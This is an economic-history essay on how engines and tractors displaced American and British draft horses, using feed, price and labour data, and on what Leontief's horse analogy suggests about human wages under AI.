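# Why draft horses lost their work, and what that predicts for human wages under AI

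## What is being compared when people are likened to draft horses?

Horses and mules did most of the heavy pulling in the American economy until engines replaced them in the first half of the twentieth century. They drew ploughs on farms, and carts, carriages and omnibuses in towns. Around 1980 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that computers might do to workers what tractors had done to draft animals, and his comparison is now common in arguments about artificial intelligence and wages.

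For most of the nineteenth century, the use of machines and the number of horses grew together. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), count more than 21 million horses and mules in the United States in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, even as the telegraph and the railway spread. The number of horses also grew faster than the number of people, from one horse for every five Americans in 1860 to one for every three by 1910, according to a history of the working horse published by PSPA.

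*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) dates the peak number of horses and mules on farms to 1918, at 26.7 million. Workstock, meaning animals aged three and over, peaked in 1923 at 20.7 million. By 1960 about 3 million animals remained, almost nine-tenths fewer than in 1918. The number of horses off the farm fell earlier and faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925. Farmers owned about a million tractors in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960.

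### Leontief's argument

Leontief won the Nobel prize in 1973 for a method of tracing what each industry buys from every other. His *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief 1979), based on testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, begins with telephone exchanges. A million long-distance calls had once needed several thousand operators, but needed several hundred ten years later and a few dozen by 1979. Productivity, measured as calls per operator, rose as a result. Leontief wrote that it would be highest with one operator left and become infinite on the day that operator lost the job.

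Leontief then applied the same measure to farming. When a constant harvest is divided by a shrinking number of horses, the "productivity" of horses rises every year, while that of tractors falls as their number grows. By Olmstead and Rhode's figures, American farmers harvested roughly the same area in 1960 as in 1910, so acres per horse or mule rose about ninefold between 1918 and 1960, while acres per tractor fell by more than three-quarters after 1929. A farmer who chose between the two on this measure would have bought horses, even though, as Leontief pointed out, horses were becoming a steadily worse bargain as tractors improved. Output per worker can likewise rise fastest in a trade that is getting rid of its workers, so a rising figure is poor evidence that their jobs are safe.

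Leontief gave two reasons for workers to fear new machines, even though two centuries of machinery had made people richer. The first was that earlier machines had replaced muscle, while the new ones were taking over the work of the human nervous system, in services as well as in factories. He wrote this in *The Distribution of Work and Income*, a 1982 Scientific American essay that the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. The second was that working hours had stopped falling. The average manufacturing week had shrunk from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which Leontief saw as unemployment that workers had voluntarily shared among themselves while their pay rose. In 1977 the normal week was still 41.8 hours. If workers no longer took the gains from machinery as leisure, he expected some of them to lose their jobs.

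He considered the usual remedies and found most of them inadequate. A drastic general wage cut would hold off machines only temporarily. In a 1983 newsletter piece, which Conversable Economist also reprints, he wrote that, similarly, a farmer could not have postponed the tractor by feeding the horses fewer oats. Favouring labour-intensive methods would slow technical progress and do more harm than the unemployment. Investment would create some jobs, but the cost of each had risen from $10,000 twenty years earlier to $20,000 in 1979, and he thought it would easily reach $50,000 in another twenty years. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and ran with fewer than fifty men a shift.

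Leontief's remaining option was a shorter working week, combined with what he called income policies. Government would top up family incomes through the tax system, Social Security, medical insurance, welfare and unemployment benefits, and might pay people on short hours a supplement, as in Europe. The 1982 essay explains the need for these policies with a parable. Adam and Eve lived well without working, but if modern people found themselves back in Eden, with machines providing everything and nobody earning a wage, "everyone would starve in Paradise" without new income policies.

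His example of a good outcome was an Iowa farm family. In the 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. By 1982 it worked far less and lived far better. Its earnings from labour had hardly grown, but it now drew a large income from its machinery. Conversable Economist objects that agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30 per cent to 2–3 per cent over those fifty years, so roughly nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left farming. The objection is a good one, because the example covers only households that ended up owning the machines, for whom the change was painless.

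Mabry and Sharplin, in *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, replied a few years later that human wants have no limit, so free markets would always provide work for people who wanted it. They cited failed forecasts. In 1961, one writer had said that 160,000 jobless people in Detroit would probably never build cars again, but 300,000 new jobs followed within four years. Like Leontief, Mabry and Sharplin expected shorter hours, but they thought people would choose them freely as they grew richer, whereas Leontief thought the market had stopped delivering them a generation earlier.

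### What he did and did not say

Leontief did not write the line most often attributed to him, "Humans could go the way of horses". Edwards (2026), in *'Humans could go the way of horses'*, attributes it to him in the opening paragraph and withdraws the attribution in a footnote. The article reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs, a far smaller share than horses lost.

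The original sentence comes from a 1983 conference paper. As writers usually quote it, Leontief predicted that "the role of humans as the most important factor of production" would diminish in the way that the role of horses in farming was "first diminished and then eliminated" by the tractor. A database of writings on work, which lists the paper as Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, has a different wording, in which he speaks of "man's role" and of horses decreasing until tractors had replaced them all. Both wordings are about a role in production, but the short version turns this into a prediction about human beings themselves.

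Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Leontief's sentence without its references to farming and tractors, and complain that he missed important differences between people and horses, including that people own property, vote and enjoy one another's company. The complaint is unfair at least about voting. Leontief had written in 1979 that "Human beings are not horses; they can reason," and added that in a democracy they can also vote, which his remedies depended on.

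### How the warning fared

When Leontief's Scientific American essay appeared in September 1982, American unemployment had just passed 10 per cent, and he saw this as part of a rise from one business cycle to the next. That rise did not continue. The rate fell back below 10 per cent in mid-1983 and was 5.5 per cent or lower in several later periods. Conversable Economist concludes that Leontief was wrong about unemployment but much closer to right about inequality, and that he wrote very little about the new industries that technology creates. Wage data don't strongly support either side. According to the essay *learning more from horse employment history*, the median real wage in the United States has not fallen since then, but it is only a little above its 1979 level.

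### Some terms

Joblessness, pay and inequality did not move together after 1983, and economists have separate terms for such things. A small farm, with invented dollar amounts, can illustrate most of these terms.

Marginal product is the value of the extra output from one more worker, horse or machine. Suppose a fifth horse would let a farmer plant a few more acres and earn an extra $60 a year. The fifth horse's marginal product is $60 a year. Now the farmer buys a tractor that can plough those acres without the fifth horse. The horse is as strong as before, but its marginal product drops to the value of whatever odd jobs are left, say $10 a year.

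Upkeep cost covers a horse's feed, shelter, veterinary care and the time spent looking after it. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. If upkeep comes to $45, the fifth horse is worth keeping before the tractor arrives but not afterwards. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) explains the whole decline by saying that "at the margin the horse was not worth its feed and care". The same reasoning resolves Leontief's paradox. The harvest per working horse was huge in 1960 because so few horses were still at work, but adding one more would have earned its owner almost nothing.

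The human counterpart of a horse's upkeep is the subsistence wage, the lowest wage a person can live on. If the barest food, rent and clothing cost $40 a day, a job that pays $30 a day cannot support a worker, even one willing to take it.

Real wages are wages adjusted for prices. Suppose a worker's pay drops from $200 a day to $150 while machines cut all prices in half. The $150 now buys what $300 bought before, so the real wage has risen by half. Cheaper goods also lower the subsistence wage, so a fall in money wages alone is little evidence that workers are worse off.

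A substitute takes over an input's work, and a complement makes that input more valuable. The same machine can substitute for some workers and complement others. The tractor substituted for the horse team but complemented the farmer who drove it, because one person could now work more land and finish on time. It also substituted for hired hands, and Olmstead and Rhode report that doing without hired help was one of the tractor's main attractions.

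The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work, with the rest going to owners of property. If a country earns $1,000 and pays $600 of it in wages, the share is 60 per cent. If machines then raise income to $2,000 and wages to $800, the share falls to 40 per cent even though workers earn more. In *Jobs threatened by machines*, Porter (2016) interviews the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who has modelled a gloomier case in which robots raise output while "capital wins and all labor can lose". The labour share falls in both cases, so a falling share alone doesn't show whether workers are earning more or less.

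### Five claims in one comparison

These terms make it easier to see that the comparison with horses combines several claims. The claims can come true separately, so each is tested separately below.

- Machines can do the work. This is a matter of engineering, and it leaves cost out. A machine that can do a job but costs more than the worker will stay in the showroom.
- Pay falls. It need not, even where machines are taking over tasks, because a machine that does half a job can make the person who does the other half worth more. Horses drew no wages, so the nearest equivalent is what a farmer would give for a horse or for a day of its work.
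- Employment falls. Here it matters whether one means a trade or the whole economy. American farming shed most of its workers in the twentieth century, yet total employment, as Porter notes, has grown throughout the modern age. Leontief's fear was for the total.
- Pay falls below upkeep. Wages can sink a long way and still cover food and rent. Below that line anyone who lives by work alone needs money from somewhere else, and so property, family and the state come into it. A horse had only its owner.
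- The population itself shrinks. Horses were livestock, and owners could simply stop raising them. Nobody settles the number of people that way. Leontief predicted nothing of the kind, and in 1979 he mentioned a sudden fall in population only as something that would make technological unemployment disappear.

Even the number of horses eventually stopped depending on the work they did. A 1999 government survey found about 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States. More than 3 million of them were on farms, which Olmstead and Rhode note is more than in 1960. People kept almost all of these animals for recreation.

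## Why did steam leave horses in work when the petrol engine did not?

Steam engines took work from horses throughout the nineteenth century, yet the number of horses kept rising. Petrol engines began taking work from horses on a large scale after 1910, and fifty years later few working horses remained. Most of the difference comes from the range of jobs each engine could do. A locomotive could go only where there was track, so nearly everything it carried still needed a horse at both ends of the journey. Cars, lorries and eventually tractors could do almost everything a horse did. The rest comes from how fast the work was growing. Haulage boomed in the nineteenth century, while American farmers stopped adding cropland around 1920.

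### Canals and railways

The first big gain in what a horse could move came from towing boats, without an engine. According to the London Canal Museum's *18th century goods transport*, a packhorse carried about 180 kg and a horse with a cart managed at most 2 tonnes, but one horse could tow a boat loaded with 50 tonnes. Horses pulling wagons on bad roads moved much less than 2 tonnes each, and Mosaic Projects' *Navigable waterways of England and Wales* reproduces a table in which hauling one broad-canal bargeload by wagon over soft roads would take 80 horses.

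Economists separate two effects of an improvement like this. The substitution effect is the reduction in horses needed to move the same goods, here from 80 to one. The scale effect is the extra work for horses when cheaper carriage leads people to send more goods. Unless traffic on a route grew 80-fold, the towpath employed fewer horses than the old road had, and any overall gain in work for horses had to come from elsewhere, such as carting goods to and from the wharves.

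The Erie Canal, 363 miles across New York State, relied on horses and mules to tow boats into the twentieth century, according to a talk on working horses by the historian Ann Greene, published by PSPA. In Britain, a few horses were still towing boats in the mid-1960s, according to the Canal & River Trust.

Railways were a harsher test, because the locomotive replaced the animal itself. Before the railway opened in 1830, 22 regular coaches and about seven occasional ones ran between Liverpool and Manchester. Full, they could carry 688 people a day, according to an 1832 account in The Peel Web's *The benefits of railways*. The railway carried more than a thousand a day, at half the price of an inside coach seat. *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), a history of Victorian road traffic, counts 29 coaches on the route in early 1830, four in 1831 and one in 1833. Doncaster, a town that depended on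 passing coaches, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after five years of railway links, and property there lost at least a quarter of its value.

But the new passengers had to get to and from the station. As early as 1839 the coach magnate George Sherman expected omnibuses and cabs to employ more horses than the long-distance coaches ever had, and he was right. The number of British horses pulling commercial passenger vehicles rose from 103,000 in 1851 to 464,000 in 1901, and the number pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000. Horses also became more expensive, with one railway company paying 23 per cent more for the same type of animal in 1872 than it had five years earlier. Since prices and numbers both rose, the most likely cause is growing demand.

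Greene gives two technical reasons why locomotives didn't take over short trips: they needed track, and getting up steam took so much time and fuel that frequent stops were wasteful. American railway companies also built separate stations, as many as six in one city, and used different track gauges to keep rivals out, so horses had to carry people and freight across town between lines. Steam engines were at first banned from central Philadelphia for fear of fire and explosions, so horses pulled the railway cars there, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. Railways tended to own the largest fleets of horses in nineteenth-century cities, according to *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007).

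The horse influenza of 1872 is better evidence than any of these figures that steam still needed horses. That autumn it spread through the cities of the American Northeast and then across the country. The locomotives still worked, but freight piled up at the depots and wharves because no horses were fit to cart it away. Boston's fire horses were sick too, which is partly why a fire there burned 776 buildings. Steam had created the fire horses' work. The old hand-pumped engines were light enough for men to pull, but a steam-powered pump weighed three or four tons, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Heyday of the Horse*.

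The growth in the number of American horses is weaker evidence that railways created work for them than it looks. Railway mileage rose from 9,000 to 30,000 in the 1850s, while the number of horses and mules on farms rose from 4.9 million to 7.4 million, according to the census series in USDA's *Horses and Mules*. The superintendent of the census announced that "Railroads tend to increase the number and value of horses." By 1910 farms had 24 million. Greene argues that western settlement cannot explain the rise, because most of the horses lived east of the Mississippi. That was true in 1860, but by 1910 the census regions to the west had 57 per cent of farm horses and mules, and they account for about two-thirds of the increase since 1840. The railway helped to settle those regions, but most of the horses there pulled ploughs and reapers rather than hauling goods and passengers to and from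 stations.

Cities provide a cleaner test. Morris reports that in ten large American cities the number of teamsters, who drove goods wagons, rose 328 per cent between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose 105 per cent. The number of horses in London grew from 11,000 in 1800 to 200,000 in 1900, according to The Victorian Web.

City passenger transport also shows the two effects opposing each other. Rails help horses as well as engines. In 1818 the engineer R. Stevenson, quoted in Wood's treatise on railways, reckoned that a good horse could haul eight tons on a level line. According to Morris, when omnibus companies put their vehicles on street rails, speeds rose by half and each horse could pull twice the load. Together these gains roughly tripled the passenger miles from an hour of a horse's work. Had people travelled no more than before, two-thirds of the horses would have been surplus.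 But fares fell, and by 1890 the average New Yorker took 297 horsecar rides a year, so the companies needed more horses than ever.

### Engines in the city

Pulling horsecars was also the first big city job that horses lost. Electric streetcars replaced horsecars during the 1890s, but the number of city horses still rose because wagons and carts needed more additional horses than the streetcars had displaced. Roberts's *Number And Value Of Horses* reprints an extract from the 1900 census, which found 2.9 million horses in barns and other places off the farm. Olmstead and Rhode count 3.45 million for 1910, and the number had fallen to 2.13 million by 1920.

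Horses lost their city work "function by function", as Morris puts it. Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912, when traffic counters in New York first recorded more cars than horses. Horses kept freight work the longest, but motor trucks took it over in the 1920s, and more than four in five of the remaining off-farm horses disappeared between 1920 and 1925. A few kept pulling milk and ice wagons, which stopped at every door. The change was slower in Britain, where a Board of Trade census found 2.08 million horses of all kinds in 1920 and still 1.89 million in 1924, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament.

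Trucks went from door to door on the same streets as carts. They didn't use stations, so they created no work for carts at either end of the trip. When trucks made haulage cheaper and people shipped more, the extra loads went onto more trucks. The scale effect was as strong as in the railway age, but it no longer created work for horses.

City horses had also become expensive to keep, partly because there were so many of them. Stables stood on costly land. Early in the century farmers had paid well for city manure, but by the end there was so much that stable owners had to pay to have it removed. Companies responded by keeping few horses and working them to death. Morris reports that the average streetcar horse lived barely two years.

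Greene attributes the decline of horses more to ideas than to cost, arguing that people came to believe horses were holding the country back. Middle-class reformers around 1900 wanted clean, orderly streets, blamed horses for dirt, accidents and bad public behaviour, and saw the car as a solution that needed no help from politicians. Opinion surely mattered in the cities, where passers-by bore much of the nuisance (horses and their vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900). But people at the time also calculated that a car was cheaper to run than a horse and carriage. And farmers, who had little reason to mind manure, also gave up their horses, though later.

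### Which farm jobs the tractor could do

In 1910 horses and mules pulled ploughs, disks, harrows, planters, cultivators, mowers and reapers, and took the family and its produce to town. Ploughing needed more animals than most of these jobs. White, in an encyclopedia entry on the history of the tractor, estimates that it took about 60 per cent of the power a wheat farm needed in a year. Many farmers therefore kept one or two extra horses just for the ploughing season. A machine that could only plough was worth buying if it cost less than those extra horses, but to replace the rest of the team it had to do the other jobs as well.

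Steam never replaced horses on the farm. A steam traction engine weighed more than 30,000 pounds without water, sank into all but the driest soils and sometimes exploded. After 1900, makers still built only about 4,000 a year, in a country with more than 20 million farm horses and mules. The first petrol tractors, on sale from 1902, were nearly as heavy. They could plough, harrow and drive stationary machines by belt, but only on farms big enough to have room for them.

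The Bull of 1913 was the first small, agile tractor. The Fordson, which Henry Ford began mass-producing in 1917, brought tractor ploughing to ordinary farms. It worked with the ploughs, harrows and grain harvesters that farmers already owned, and by the early 1920s it made up three-quarters of American tractor sales. It mainly replaced spare plough horses.

The Fordson could not cultivate, which means running blades between the rows of a growing crop to kill the weeds, because it sat too low and its wheels crushed the plants. Unlike wheat, corn and cotton need cultivating. A 1922 study by Gunlogson, quoted in Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2017), found that a tractor of this type could do 77 per cent of the field operations in grain but only 38 per cent in row crops. On a corn farm, the jobs the tractor could not do still took four to six horses, and five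 or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor. A farmer who bought a Fordson therefore saved perhaps one horse, and had to pay for the tractor as well as feed the remaining horses.

The tractor that broke this deadlock was International Harvester's Farmall. The company, Ford's main rival, had begun work on a general-purpose tractor by 1919. In 1921 its executives, discouraged by the cost and slow progress, voted to stop paying for it, and only a special fund set aside by the company's president kept the project going. The company built the Farmall in small numbers in 1924 and sold it widely from 1925. It stood high off the ground, its wheels fitted between the rows, and it could plough, cultivate and harvest. Because it could cultivate, it removed corn growers' strongest reason to keep a full team of horses.

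Other improvements took over smaller jobs:

- The power take-off, which International Harvester offered from 1922, is a turning shaft that drives a towed machine straight from the engine. Earlier machines drew their power from a wheel rolling along the ground, which a team could turn too. Horses had pulled combines, the machines that reap and thresh in one pass, but only in very large teams, and tractors soon pulled them more efficiently.
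- Rubber tyres arrived in 1932. They let a tractor haul loads, which had been horse work, and travel between scattered fields. Within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them.
- A small "one-plough" version of the Farmall, on sale from 1934, could replace the single horse or mule on a small farm. White traces the beginnings of the tractor's spread in the South to this machine.
- The three-point hitch, which the Irish inventor Harry Ferguson brought to Ford's tractors in 1937, took over no new job. It held the plough level over uneven ground, so the tractor did the horse's oldest job better.

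The tractor's design had settled by about 1938, and over the next thirty years tractors changed little except to get bigger and more powerful. The power lift, which Deere added in 1927, raised the implement at the end of each row, a chore that had fallen to the farmer rather than the horse.

### Wheat first, then corn

If tractors were held back by the range of jobs they could do, they should have spread first where the early models could do most of the work. Gross tested this on about 1,030 counties in twelve Midwestern states, using difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes rather than levels. The test was whether the share of farms with a tractor grew faster from census to census in counties with more of their land in wheat or in corn. Soil and climate largely decide which crop a county grows, and Gross used the crop mix of 1925, so later tractor purchases cannot have caused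 it.

Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat was associated with an extra 0.4 points of growth in tractor ownership. A county with half its land in wheat would have gained about 20 points more than a county with none. Land in corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and by 1940 corn counties had caught up.

Factory output changed at the same time. Serial numbers from the four main manufacturers show that 96 per cent of the tractors they built from 1917 to 1928 were of the old type, with a fixed distance between the wheels. From 1933 to 1940, more than 85 per cent were general-purpose models. Farmers also reported the age of their newest tractor in the 1940 census. It was much more likely to date from before 1930 in wheat counties, and from after 1935 in corn counties.

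The result held when Gross controlled for the Depression, the Dust Bowl, New Deal lending, the arrival of hybrid corn, farm size, debt and distance from dealers. Mechanical corn pickers needed a tractor, but they were probably not the main reason farmers bought one. In 1940, 55 per cent of Iowa farms had a tractor and only about 10 per cent had a picker. Gross estimates that if the early models had suited corn as well as wheat, tractor ownership in the Midwest would have been about a quarter higher in 1930.

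The study measures the spread of tractors, and farmers did not give up their horses as soon as they got a tractor. Census figures for two states give a rough idea of the lag. In 1925 Kansas, a wheat state, and Illinois, a corn state, each had about 1.2 million farm horses and mules. By 1940 Kansas had 430,000 and Illinois 630,000, and by 1950 both had a little over 200,000. That fits Gross's sequence, in which the corn state lost its horses later and then faster, although the Dust Bowl also hit Kansas hard in the 1930s and must account for part of its faster early decline.

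### Twenty years of horses and tractors together

Many farmers kept both kinds of power for years. Olmstead and Rhode's figures from the farm census show how American farms divided:

| Share of US farms (%) | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Both | 18.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
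| Neither | 23.9 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

In 1940 four out of five farmers who had a tractor still kept draft animals. Old tractors were unreliable, horses could do odd jobs, and some farmers were fond of their horses. The share of farms with both was about the same in 1954 as in 1940, but having both seems to have been a stage that farms passed through, with some farmers buying their first tractor while others sold their last team. Olmstead and Rhode reach the same view from farm size. In 1940 small farms had mostly animals, larger ones had both, and the largest were beginning to give up their animals. Many of the farms with neither probably hired a contractor with a tractor.

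The South was far behind in replacing draft animals with tractors. In the region from Kentucky to Mississippi, 66 per cent of farms had draft animals and no tractor in 1940, and 34 per cent still did in 1954, when the figure for the corn states around Illinois was under 5 per cent.

The share of farms with a tractor understates the threat to horses. In 1940 only 23 per cent of American farms had a tractor, but tractors supplied 65 per cent of the pulling power available on farms. Their share of pulling power had been 11 per cent in 1920 and 40 per cent in 1930, and it reached 97 per cent by 1960. A tractor pulled more than a team, and early buyers tended to have more land.

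Total farm pulling power also rose more than four-and-a-half times between 1910 and 1960, so farmers wanted much more of it. Tractors provided all the increase. The animals' combined power fell by about a third between 1920 and 1940 and by more than three-quarters over the next twenty years.

### When a helper becomes a replacement

Horse numbers began to fall while horses still had many jobs. City horses were already in decline between 1910 and 1920, when horse-drawn carts still moved most of the freight. On farms, even the number of working animals had peaked before the Farmall went on sale. The rule that machines complement horses as long as some job remains that only a horse can do, and replace them once none does, accurately describes the end of this history but doesn't fit the timing of its beginning.

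The historian Matthew Lowenstein puts the turning point at 1920 at the latest, because by then technology could do almost anything a horse could do, and do it better. He gave that date in a Hoover Institution interview about a paper that compares horses under engines with people under AI. It roughly fits the horse numbers, but machines could not yet do almost all of a horse's work by then, at least on corn and cotton farms. Lowenstein also says that decent roads to the farms, combines and trucks, among other things, had to come first, and some of these arrived well after 1920.

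A machine increases the work available to horses when it adds more to the jobs left to them than it takes away. The railway ended the coach trade, but it brought so many people and goods to the stations that short-haul work grew more than fourfold. The early tractor took over ploughing and created almost no new work for horses, because ploughing faster does not create more farmland. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the farmers who found their tractors profitable had added land, 120 acres on average. But total cropland was no longer growing, so these were mostly acres that a neighbour's horses no longer worked. The Farmall tractor later took over cultivating as well.

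Market conditions also mattered, especially the cost of feed and hired hands, and so did the choices of breeders, who were already raising fewer foals. But the Fordson could not work between rows of young corn, whatever the price of feed or labour.

### Confident forecasts

In the nineteenth century, some people wrongly expected canals, railways and even bicycles to replace horses. Many people who worked with horses had stopped worrying by the time petrol engines arrived, and those engines did replace horses.

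Miller, in *Book Review*, reprints a chapter of George Ellenberg's *Mule South to Tractor South* that follows the argument among American farm experts over horses and tractors. The Department of Agriculture called a conference on farm power in Chicago in October 1919. The dispute was so heated that the "tractor men" and the "horse men" met separately on the first morning. The horse trade then founded the Horse Association of America, which raised more than $70,000 in its first eight months. Its secretary, Wayne Dinsmore, told the first annual meeting in 1920 that horsemen had "been living in a fool's paradise", blindly sure that American farmers would never give up their animals. Dinsmore still thought that better publicity could save the horse, which was plausible when under 4 per cent of farms had a tractor. The Department avoided taking sides and expected farmers to keep using both.

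As late as 1937, *More Horses* in The Spectator reported that interest in farm horses and their prices were recovering in Britain, and saw good evidence that horses' superiority for certain jobs was winning permanent recognition. The number of horses on farms in England and Wales fell from 1.16 million in 1925 to 364,000 in 1951, according to Hansard (1951).

Most of these forecasters described the machines of their day correctly. In 1920 a tractor could not cultivate corn, and in 1930 it was a poor way to haul a load along a road. But they wrongly assumed that a tractor's limits were permanent. Manufacturers had every reason to reduce those limits, and did so in less than twenty years.

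In the cotton South, draft animals still did enough kinds of work that their future seemed secure. The region's leading farm journal wrote that they "had not been man's useful servant for these thousands of years" only to vanish on the orders of some inventor. The number of horses and mules on Southern farms fell from 5.6 million in 1940 to 3.8 million in 1950 and fewer than 1.5 million in 1959.

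## How did feed prices, horse prices and farm wages shape the change?

According to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), American farms still had more than 13 million horses and mules in 1943, when tractors could already do almost all of their work. Cost was part of the reason. Whether replacing a horse was worth the money depended on the prices of feed, horses, tractors and labour. As tractors spread, feed and horses got cheaper, which kept many horses in work, above all in the South. Farmers still replaced them, because a team took far more human time than a tractor and because tractors kept improving.

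### The land that fed the horses

Feeding a farm horse took about three acres, a large part of the land it worked. On the central Illinois farms described in *The Horse and the Tractor* (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, 1921), each horse worked about 18.6 acres of crops, so its feed took up roughly a sixth. The national share was higher. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that between 1880 and 1920 farm horses and mules ate the produce of about 22 per cent of all harvested cropland, and animals in cities and mines another 5 per cent.

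In 1915, the peak year, American horses and mules ate the produce of about 93 million acres of cropland. Farm animals accounted for 79 million of those acres, and animals kept elsewhere for the other 14 million. The total fell to 65 million acres by 1930 and 5 million by 1960. The land freed was equal to two-thirds of all the cropland harvested in 1920 in the territory of the Louisiana Purchase. Farm horses and mules also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910. By 1960 most of that pasture supported dairy cows and beef cattle.

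American farmers could therefore sell more food without ploughing new land. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra supply almost certainly pushed down crop and livestock prices between the wars, which added to the pressure for government farm programmes. Feed prices fell along with other crop prices.

Farmers could grow feed themselves, unlike petrol. The Horse Association of America blamed many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s on farmers giving up this advantage. Olmstead and Rhode doubt that tractor expenses were a heavy burden in the long run, because in 1955 farmers spent only about 6 per cent of their farm and living expenses on buying, fuelling and repairing tractors. These expenses may have mattered more in a bad year. In *Tractor and Horse Power in the Wheat Area of South Dakota*, Hampson and Christophersen (1932) found that farms with one tractor ran it for 134 hours per 100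 acres of crops in 1930 but only 81 hours in 1931. One possible reason they gave was that fuel had become more expensive relative to the prices farmers received, though drought and grasshoppers had also left less to harvest.

### How tractors made horses cheaper

Suppose a Kansas wheat farmer buys a tractor and sells four horses. A working horse lasts a decade or more, so the price of those four falls until another farmer is willing to buy them. The Kansas farmer also no longer needs about twelve acres of feed. Selling that feed, or whatever crop replaces it, pushes crop prices down a little further. A Mississippi farmer considering a tractor now finds mules cheaper to buy and feed, and puts off the decision.

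After allowing for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Tractor prices also fell sharply (in January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395), but horse prices fell almost as fast.

Horses were durable and their number could not change much in the short run, so their price adjusted until they could compete with tractors. Olmstead and Rhode use this to explain why earlier cost studies, covering several decades, had found so little difference in cost between the two. Similar costs are to be expected during such a change, and they are poor evidence that the two technologies were equally good.

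Some comparisons even found horses cheaper than tractors. A 1926 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, cites a US Department of Agriculture bulletin on the winter wheat belt, where power and labour for nine field operations cost an average of 35 per cent less per acre with horses. The report comes from a defender of the horse, but even if the figures were right, buying a tractor could still have made sense for wheat farmers. Olmstead and Rhode point out that a two-horse team might plough an acre more cheaply than a small tractor but not plough enough acres before the season ended. A family that could plant more land with a tractor could earn more, even if each acre cost more to work. They take this idea from A. V. Chayanov, who studied Russian peasant farms that had trouble hiring workers.

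The delay was longest in the South. From Kentucky to Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. The general slump in farm prices must explain some of that fall, and the arrival of animals displaced from northern farms and cities must explain some of the rest. Company records show that Caterpillar's dealers in California also shipped horses they had taken in part-exchange to the South, to keep them off the local market. Between 1930 and 1940, the pulling power of farm animals fell by about 18 per cent nationally but rose by 4 per cent in the Kentucky-to-Mississippi region.

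Southern farmers had other reasons besides cheap animals to delay buying tractors. Csorba, a Department of Agriculture economist, wrote that labour there was relatively cheap and that a farmer with a small allotment of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford a tractor and its implements without also doing paid work for neighbours. Cotton also needed many workers at picking time, so a landowner who let workers go in spring because a tractor could do the ploughing might not find enough pickers in autumn.

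### Why cheap feed did not save the horse

Cheaper feed lowered the amount a horse had to earn to be worth keeping, so it is not obvious why horses failed to earn it. The essay from Equitable Growth discusses this difficulty using the standard argument that when machines lower the price of goods, customers spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs for the displaced workers. According to the essay, the same argument applies just as well to the oats, apples and grooming a horse needs, so it would have wrongly predicted that there would always be enough for horses to do.

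England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million in 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms*, quoted in Greenspun (2008), *Will smarter computers replace humans?*. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all of the horses could have stayed in work, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed."

This is true, but it does not explain why the value of the horses' work fell further than the price of their feed. One reason is that feed had other buyers. Cattle and hogs eat corn and hay, and land that grows oats can grow food for people. As horses disappeared, cows took over their pasture, and that demand limited how far the price of feed could fall. Only farmers and hauliers wanted a horse's pulling power, and once a tractor could plough more cheaply, there was no other demand to limit the fall in what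 they would pay for it.

Feed made up 72 per cent of the cost of keeping a horse in Illinois between 1913 and 1918, according to Handschin and colleagues, with the rest going on care, shelter, harness, interest and sundries. Each horse worked about 928 hours a year, or 93 ten-hour days, but had to be fed all year. They noted that a farmer could lay off a hired man when there was no work, but not a horse. Horses had less work on small farms. *Horses, tractors and farm equipment*, a study by Hopkins from the era of horse farming, found that on Iowa farms without tractors, each horse handled 12.5 acres of crops where the farm had under 80 acres and 25 acres where it had between 120 and 150.

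Tractors also cost money when idle. One of the larger tractors in the South Dakota study worked only ten days in 1930 and cost $24.40 per working day, while another worked 117 days at about $7 a day. But nearly half the yearly cost of a small tractor was fuel and oil, which it used only when running.

Labor was the other large cost of using horses. Department of Agriculture economists estimated that by 1944 the tractor was saving 940 million hours of field work a year, compared with 1917–1921, and 760 million hours of tending animals. Farmers saved roughly another 1.1 billion hours by growing less feed, though part of that saving was due to cars and trucks. Growing feed and tending animals thus accounted for about two-thirds of the hours saved. Higher farm wages made horses more expensive to drive, tend and grow feed for.

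### A mule's account for 1943

The accounts of a single animal show most clearly how much each of these costs mattered. James and Barlow (1944), in *Farm Mechanization*, surveyed 61 farms on the northern coastal plain of North Carolina that did most of their work with tractors, and compared them with 128 farms in the area that used mules. The survey is useful because it gives the prices of feed, labour, mules and tractors in the same place at the same time.

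A mule cost $197.87 a year to keep, including $143.82 for feed (60 bushels of corn and three tons of peanut hay). After subtracting $12 for the value of its manure, each of the roughly 800 hours it worked cost 23 cents. A medium-sized tractor cost 54 cents an hour, without the driver, and replaced about six mules.

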